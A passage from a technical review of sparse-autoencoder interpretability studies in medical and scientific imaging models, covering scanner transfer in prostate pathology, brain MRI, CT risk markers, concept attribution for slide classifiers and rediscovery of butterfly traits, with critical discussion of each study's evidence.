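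On the Leica scans, the system agreed with the pathologists almost as well as they agreed with one another (κ 0.751 to 0.836). But the grades depend on all 2,048 features, and PAR has no outlines of structures, so this agreement doesn't show that the named features still mark the right glands.

PAR does isolate the scanner's effect, because the patients, stain and pathologists' grades are the same for every scan of a slide. The system's grades on Leica and Hamamatsu scans agreed with a κ of 0.741, compared with 0.872 for Leica and a third scanner. Checking the SAE's reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem, because the median was nearly the same on Leica scans (0.26) and Hamamatsu scans (0.25). However, the named features' share of total activation in tumour tissue fell from 0.38 to 0.31. Part of this drop may reflect a change in the grading network's decisions, since that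 network determined which tissue counted as tumour. A network that read UNI2-h's activations without an SAE also did worse on Hamamatsu scans, so Zafeiriou and colleagues suspect the loss occurs before the SAE.

They also removed the named features before the grading network. This eliminated 97.6 percent of its predictions of pattern 3, 48.7 percent of pattern 4 and 89.9 percent of pattern 5. On a subset of 100 slides, each removal had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of the same size, none of which changed the number of predictions by more than about 31 percent. The random features fired about as often as the named ones, but the researchers did not match them for strength or for the type of tissue in which they fire, so they were fairly weak controls.

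These removal results all come from PANDA, the collection used to train the system. The study lists feature removal as one use of the other hospital's patches but reports no figures for it. The named features were still associated with a structure at the second hospital, but their causal effect there remains untested.

Pathologists' annotations in public collections provided both the names and the reference answers. When testing the maps on GleasonXAI, the researchers made sure the pathologists who judged a map had not labelled its training data. But they don't report that any pathologist examined the individual features, and they leave for future work a study of pathologists grading with the maps.

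### Brain scans from a second cohort

In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a vision-only encoder for brain MRI. They trained an SAE on 13,218 scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, and applied it unchanged to 1,266 scans from an Australian study.

Age is the main confounder, because older people have both more shrinkage of the brain and more Alzheimer's disease. The researchers therefore used partial correlations:

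partial correlation = (r_FD − r_FA × r_DA) ÷ √((1 − r_FA²)(1 − r_DA²))

Here r_FD is the correlation between feature and diagnosis, r_FA between feature and age, and r_DA between diagnosis and age. If these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so age explains the whole association. The correction mattered a lot because every feature correlated more strongly with age than with the diagnosis.

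The features' partial correlations with the diagnosis followed a similar pattern in both cohorts (r = 0.89), so the features most closely linked to Alzheimer's disease in one cohort tended to be so in the other. This doesn't show that the links were equally strong, because r could be 1 even if every link were half as strong in the Australian data. The study's headline figure of 0.97 compares how strongly the top 16 features fire in the two cohorts, which is weaker evidence about what they represent. Nerrise and colleagues could not test whether the features predict who will develop Alzheimer's disease in the Australian cohort, because only 11 of its patients with mild cognitive impairment developed it.

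They also found between 11 and 29 features per layer that were associated with the scanner's manufacturer, mostly in the last three layers.

### Removing features tied to a scanner

If some features mainly reflect the scanner, removing them might help a classifier work elsewhere. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EXPOSE* with H0-mini, another vision-only encoder for tissue images. They used prostate samples from one hospital, including 8,141 that had gone through two different scanners.

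They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on both sets of scans, then a linear classifier that used the features to identify the scanner. Since both sets show the same tissue, the classifier couldn't rely on differences between patients, so the features with the largest weights should reflect the scanner. The features that best predicted cancer relapse mostly had small weights, which suggests that the SAE partly separated information about relapse from information about the scanner. But a small weight doesn't prove that a feature is independent of the scanner, because another feature may carry the same information.

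The researchers then set the features most indicative of the second scanner to zero, which they call masking. They trained a new classifier on scans from the first scanner to predict relapse within five years. The baselines were a classifier trained on H0-mini's original embeddings and one trained on all the SAE features. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Test images in the study by Witte and colleagues | Original embedding | All SAE features | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
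|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First scanner | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Second scanner | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thinner slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thicker slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Average of the last four sets | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

None of the last four sets comes from another hospital, although Witte and colleagues describe them as unseen domains. On these sets, masking 3,500 features raised the average AUROC by 0.7 points over the original embedding and by 1.3 points over the full set of SAE features. The original embedding was still the best on thinner slices.

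The improvement probably did not come from removing information about the scanner. The largest gain was on samples from another part of the prostate, which had the same scanner, staining time and slice thickness as the training images. On the second scanner, whose features the researchers had masked, the AUROC was slightly lower than with all SAE features. Masking 3,500 features removes 91 percent of the dictionary, so the classifier may overfit less because it has only 340 inputs left. Masking 3,500 random features would have tested this, but the researchers report random masking only for a measure of how the images cluster, not for relapse prediction.

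The researchers tried 13 levels of masking, and masking 3,500 features scored best on the same test sets, so the gain would probably be smaller on new test sets. Masking 1,024 features lowered the average to 60.2. Masking 256 is closer to the original idea of removing only scanner features, and it raised the AUROC on the second scanner by 0.3 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

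### Transfer in vision-language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a named SAE feature for a domain concept in a VLM at a second hospital and repeated the intervention there. Remote sensing and ecology don't seem to have a comparable study either. *MedSAE* describes robustness across institutions and patient populations as an open question, and Wesp and colleagues leave comparing concepts between models to future work.

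The closest study is by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, whose RadVLM settings from MIMIC-CXR also improved reports on IU-Xray. They conclude that the features belong to the model and aren't artifacts of the training data, but the result doesn't establish this. More thorough reports could score better at any hospital where the model misses findings, whichever features the intervention alters. However, the CheXbert score, which measures agreement with the radiologist's report on 14 labels, rose from 47.7 to 50.3 percent on MIMIC-CXR but fell from 49.2 to 47.0 percent on IU-Xray. Of the study's measures, the CheXbert score is among the closest to a test of domain concepts.

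MedGemma's feature for formal wording is the other example. Removing it made answers more consistent on both American and Spanish X-rays, but the wording of a question isn't a radiological concept.

Tests of a VLM's behaviour are easier to repeat because they don't need an SAE. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorted models by how much their answers depend on the X-ray. Every model fell into the same category on 1,380 questions about CheXpert images as it had on MIMIC-CXR. Such a test is a sensible first step at a new hospital because removing a visual feature can't reveal much about a model that ignores the image.

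Researchers could run the missing study on public data by selecting and validating an effusion feature on MIMIC-CXR, fixing every setting, and then repeating both the held-out tests and the ablation on CheXpert. They would also have to check what the VLM was trained on. MedCLIP was trained partly on CheXpert, so using CheXpert would not test it on a new hospital, even if the SAE had never processed an image from that dataset.

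## When the hypothesis is about the field itself

A pathologist may care more about a tumour than about the model that classifies it. If a model can predict a mutation from a tissue slide, and nobody knows how the mutation changes the tissue, the patterns the model relies on could reveal something new about the disease. This requires evidence for two separate claims. Interventions on the model can support the claim that it uses a pattern to predict the mutation. The claim that the pattern accompanies the mutation in patients requires observations of patients or tissue that were not used to find the pattern.

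Suppose a laboratory used a weaker dye in the year when it prepared most of its slides of mutated tumours. A classifier trained on those slides has a feature for pale tissue. Removing the feature lowers the average predicted probability of the mutation from 80 to 50 percent, and removing matched controls lowers it by only 2 percentage points, so the classifier evidently uses it. A pathologist then examines 200 tumours from a laboratory that dyes every slide the same way. Of the 100 with the mutation, 30 look pale, as do 31 of the 100 without it, so the hypothesis that mutated tumours are paler fails.

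A feature for dividing cells might show the reverse pattern. The pathologist finds many dividing cells in 50 of the mutated tumours and 20 of the others, but removing the feature doesn't change the model's predictions, because the model can already make them from the dye.

### Splitting a slide classifier's evidence into named concepts

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOPE, a method that turns a classifier's evidence into a short description in pathologists' vocabulary. SCOPE uses the text vectors of 989 terms, such as "signet ring cell", as its dictionary instead of training an SAE. The terms come from the captions of a collection based on educational pathology videos. A language model removed diagnosis names from the list so that the answer couldn't leak into the explanation.

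PathGen-CLIP-L, a contrastive VLM for pathology, turns each small tile of a slide into a vector. The classifier computes a weighted average z of these vectors and multiplies it by its weights w to get a score. SCOPE then looks for a few terms whose vectors add up to approximately z:

u = the u ≥ 0 that minimises ‖Cu − z‖² + 2λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₉₈₉)

The columns of C are the terms' vectors, and uₖ is the amount of term k. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so the method first centres each kind on its own average. The score then splits into

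score = sum of uₖ(cₖ · w) over all terms + residual + constant

Suppose a slide has coefficients of 0.4 for "perinuclear halo" and 0.2 for "necrosis", and the products cₖ · w are 1.5 and −1. The two concepts contribute 0.6 and −0.2 to the score. If the score is 1.0 and the constant is zero, the residual is 0.6, so the named concepts leave more than half of the score unexplained.

The split adds up exactly for any list of vectors, because the residual absorbs whatever they miss, so an exact sum doesn't show that the names are right. The split does describe the classifier's arithmetic correctly. If the tile weights stay fixed, subtracting a term's share from z changes the score by exactly that term's contribution. But the term's vector may not mark what the term names in an image. In PathGen-CLIP-L, for example, the vectors for "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", an abnormal skin cell, are nearly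 identical.

To describe a whole class, the researchers average the contributions over many slides and have GPT-5.2 write one to three sentences from the resulting list. They tested these descriptions on seven tasks where the answer is known, such as distinguishing two kinds of lung cancer. A pathologist approved reference descriptions for 11 classes, and GPT-5.2 counted the matching claims. The scores in the table are averages over the classes:

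| How the terms were chosen | F1 against the reference |
|---|---:|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Similarity of every term to each tile | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms for each tile | 0.31 |
| Sparse sum for each tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse sum for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

The method in the second row gave descriptions no better than random ones, although its classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.88. A classifier can evidently predict well from concept scores even when most of the concepts are misnamed. The scoring of the descriptions seems sound, since its F1 scores correlated at 0.87 with those from a pathologist's grading of 47 descriptions. SCOPE's ranked terms matched the references far better than random terms did even before any rewriting, though GPT-5.2 might then have recognised a disease from a few terms and filled in the rest from memory.

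The F1 depends heavily on the choice of VLM. It fell to 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, two other pathology VLMs, while the average AUROC stayed above 0.86. A researcher studying an unexplained mutation would get three different hypotheses from three classifiers of similar quality, and would have no reference description to help choose between them.

Lazard and colleagues also applied three of the classifiers, without retraining, to slides from a second collection. The descriptions of the two lung cancers matched the references about as well as before, or better. The F1 score fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for a breast cancer subtype and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a genetic subtype of colon cancer. The second collection had only 73 colon slides.

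The new hypotheses come from 26 molecular tasks in eight organs. The researchers started with 35 tasks and kept those where the classifier's AUROC exceeded 0.6. SCOPE produced 34 descriptions. The one discussed in detail concerns head and neck tumours with human papillomavirus (HPV). It mentions small, dark "basaloid" cells in solid nests, a dense infiltrate of immune cells, and finer details such as gaps around the nests. Two earlier studies had found similar basaloid and immune-rich patterns, so those parts are rediscoveries. The description also compares the tissue to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The term list excludes diagnoses, so the language model probably added that comparison.

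Nobody has yet tested the finer details on independent tissue, though they were at least written down before any such test. Even the immune-cell finding needs careful interpretation, because HPV-positive tumours often arise in the tonsils, which contain many immune cells in healthy people too. A fair test would compare tumours from the same site. Lazard and colleagues suggest that experts grade the proposed concepts in new patients and check whether the grades are associated with the class.

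### Risk markers from CT scans, reports and laboratory tests

Holland and colleagues use SAE features to study disease, without making a claim about the model. In their method, Glyph, they treat the features as measurements of patients and look for the ones that precede disease. The CT features come from Merlin, a VLM for abdominal scans, and the others come from a text model and a model of laboratory results. To choose the diseases, the researchers ranked 1,278 possible diagnoses by how well the three models' embeddings predicted them at the hospital used for discovery. They took the top 150 and removed nine that weren't clear diseases, so the remaining 141 are not a random selection.

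Replacing the embeddings with SAE features cost little for scans and laboratory results, but more for reports. The table gives the average AUROC over the 141 tasks:

| Type of data | Embedding, same hospital | Features, same hospital | Embedding, second hospital | Features, second hospital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CT scans | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory results | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
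| Radiology reports | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Of the three studies in this section, this one did the most to fix its hypotheses in advance. The researchers settled on 4,463 associations at the first hospital, then tested them elsewhere with the same SAEs. At a community hospital with 17,224 patients, 74.3 percent of the associations replicated. At the Mayo Clinic, in another state, 54.7 percent of those involving scans or reports replicated. The p-values are probably too small because the analysis treats repeat scans of the same patient as independent.

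For rare diseases, the replication is much weaker than it looks. A feature for cirrhosis (a scarred liver) predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. In the held-out patients from the discovery hospital, the p-value was about one in eight million. The odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the odds of cancer rise when the feature's strength rises by one standard deviation:

| Patients | Scans followed by liver cancer | Odds ratio |
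|---|---:|---:|
| Discovery | 29 | 2.45 |
| Held out, same hospital | 4 | 2.55 |
| Community hospital | 6 | 1.73 |
| Mayo Clinic | 27 | 1.64 |

Four scans, possibly from fewer than four patients, can't support a p-value that small, because the approximation behind it needs many cases. Cirrhosis is a well-established cause of liver cancer, so this result is plausible anyway. A new association with the same numbers would deserve much less confidence.

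The researchers then adjusted each association for age, sex and four other patient characteristics, and for up to ten other features. At the discovery hospital, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations remained. The number of diseases associated with a feature for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) fell from 68 to 14. Only one of its ten associations with liver and spleen diseases remained after adjustment for cirrhosis and other factors, compared with six of nine for the cirrhosis feature. Ascites accompanies later liver disease but apparently adds little information once cirrhosis is known. The adjusted results are less firmly established than the original associations because the computer selected the other features separately at each site, and the results were sensitive to a cutoff that the researchers had picked by inspection.

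Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may have learned a sign of disease that radiologists haven't recognised. Their evidence is an unnamed CT feature, I87, which was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases. Of these associations, 93 held up at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic, and 52 remained at the discovery hospital after adjustment. Covering parts of 15 scans traced the feature to the liver, the spleen and nearby structures. Its link to later illness seems real, but nobody knows what it measures. Merlin was trained on diagnosis codes as well as scans and reports, so the feature could combine several visible signs of poor health. Radiologists can't look for it independently until someone can describe it.

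A second CT feature, I76, was associated with later sepsis, but automatic naming failed because reports didn't consistently mention what it responds to. Radiologists who looked at the scans saw badly distended, fluid-filled bowel. The association is medically plausible because earlier research had linked bowel obstruction to infection. But the radiologists named the feature only once its association with sepsis had drawn attention to it. Radiologists who don't know the outcomes still need to grade bowel distension on new scans.

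To find out what was new, an AI agent screened 342,647 papers and extracted 411 known markers for 21 diseases. Adding ten Glyph features per disease raised the average AUROC in held-out patients from 0.749 to 0.774, but made no difference for dementia. The features contain some extra information, but a feature missing from the agent's list isn't necessarily a discovery. For one type of heart failure, a missing feature measures nitrogen waste in the blood, a sign of failing kidneys. The study describes links between kidney findings and later cardiovascular disease as already published.

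### Rediscovering labels that the SAE never received

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tests the use that Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs by checking whether an SAE can find concepts that people already know but that its training left out. The paper claims no new findings. Most of its experiments use DINOv3, a vision-only encoder.

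They trained SAEs on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, then tested them on ADE20K, a set of images in which people had outlined about 150 kinds of object and surface. For each kind, they found the single feature that best predicted the outlined patches. They scored features by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They compared the SAEs with three older methods. K-means sorts patches into clusters, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and SemiNMF rebuilds activations as sums of directions without requiring sparsity.

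| Method | Average precision | Classes with a precision of at least 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.389 | 57.6% |
| Same SAE design, Perception Encoder | 0.110 | 9.2% |

The SAEs had 16,384 features to search and PCA had 256 components, so the SAEs may have beaten PCA partly because they offered more candidates. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so the number of candidates isn't the whole explanation. An SAE with random weights would have been another useful baseline. The last row matters for VLMs because Perception Encoder learned by matching images with text. Beattie and colleagues suspect that this kind of training makes activations harder to split into concepts, but one encoder of each kind is too few to tell.

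For a specialised field, researchers trained an SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others in which body parts were outlined. For seven of the ten parts, at least one feature detected the part with an average precision of 0.3 or higher. Parts that covered more image patches were easier to recover.

The closest case to real research involves *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species have evolved subspecies that look almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by small differences on the wings. The researchers trained SAEs on 24,800 photographs and ranked the features for three pairs of lookalikes by

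selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

which is 0 for a feature that can't separate the two subspecies and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. The ranking used the subspecies labels but no list of traits. A butterfly expert among the authors then examined the top five features for each pair. The highest-ranked feature always matched a known trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing, and so did 60 to 100 percent of the five. One of the photographs that most strongly activated a feature for *H. melpomene* turned out to be a mislabelled *H. erato*.

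Biologists had described these traits long before, so the answers were fixed in advance, but the matching of features to traits was less strict. The expert decided whether a feature fitted a known trait after seeing it, and the study doesn't mention mixing in lower-ranked features as a check. The five features for each pair could also come from different SAEs, so some may show the same trait.

### From known findings to new ones

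Rediscovering known findings is a reasonable minimum requirement for a method. One that can't find the dorsal fin of a fish is unlikely to find a trait that biologists have overlooked, and testing on known cancers showed that one method's descriptions were no better than random. Success is weaker evidence that a method can find something new, because known patterns tend to be easier to find. People usually notice common and conspicuous patterns first, and the fish experiment recovered those best.

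Language also favors known findings. A pathology VLM learns from captions by people who already knew what each cancer looks like, and SCOPE can only use terms on its list. It could describe a new pattern as a combination of those terms, but not one that needs a new word. Adding missing terms from the reference descriptions raised its average F1 by about 5 points, a correction nobody could make for an unknown pattern. SAE features aren't limited to existing terms, though they may end up without a name, like I87.

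Known answers also let experts discard the mistakes. Lazard and colleagues repeated the writing and scoring of SCOPE's descriptions 20 times, and on average 47 percent of the claims matched the references. Some of the other claims may be true but more specific than the references. Still, if the 34 new descriptions are no more accurate, many of their claims are probably wrong, and a pathologist wouldn't know which. Among the top five butterfly features, only those that matched no known trait could be new to biologists, but they could also reflect lighting or the way a specimen was pinned. The butterfly study did not follow them up.

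A harder test would use a finding that scientists established only after the model's training data ended. Researchers would run the method on older images and record its highest-ranked hypotheses before comparing them with the later finding. They would also need to count how many of the other hypotheses failed on new specimens, because a method that proposes hundreds of patterns could match the finding by luck.
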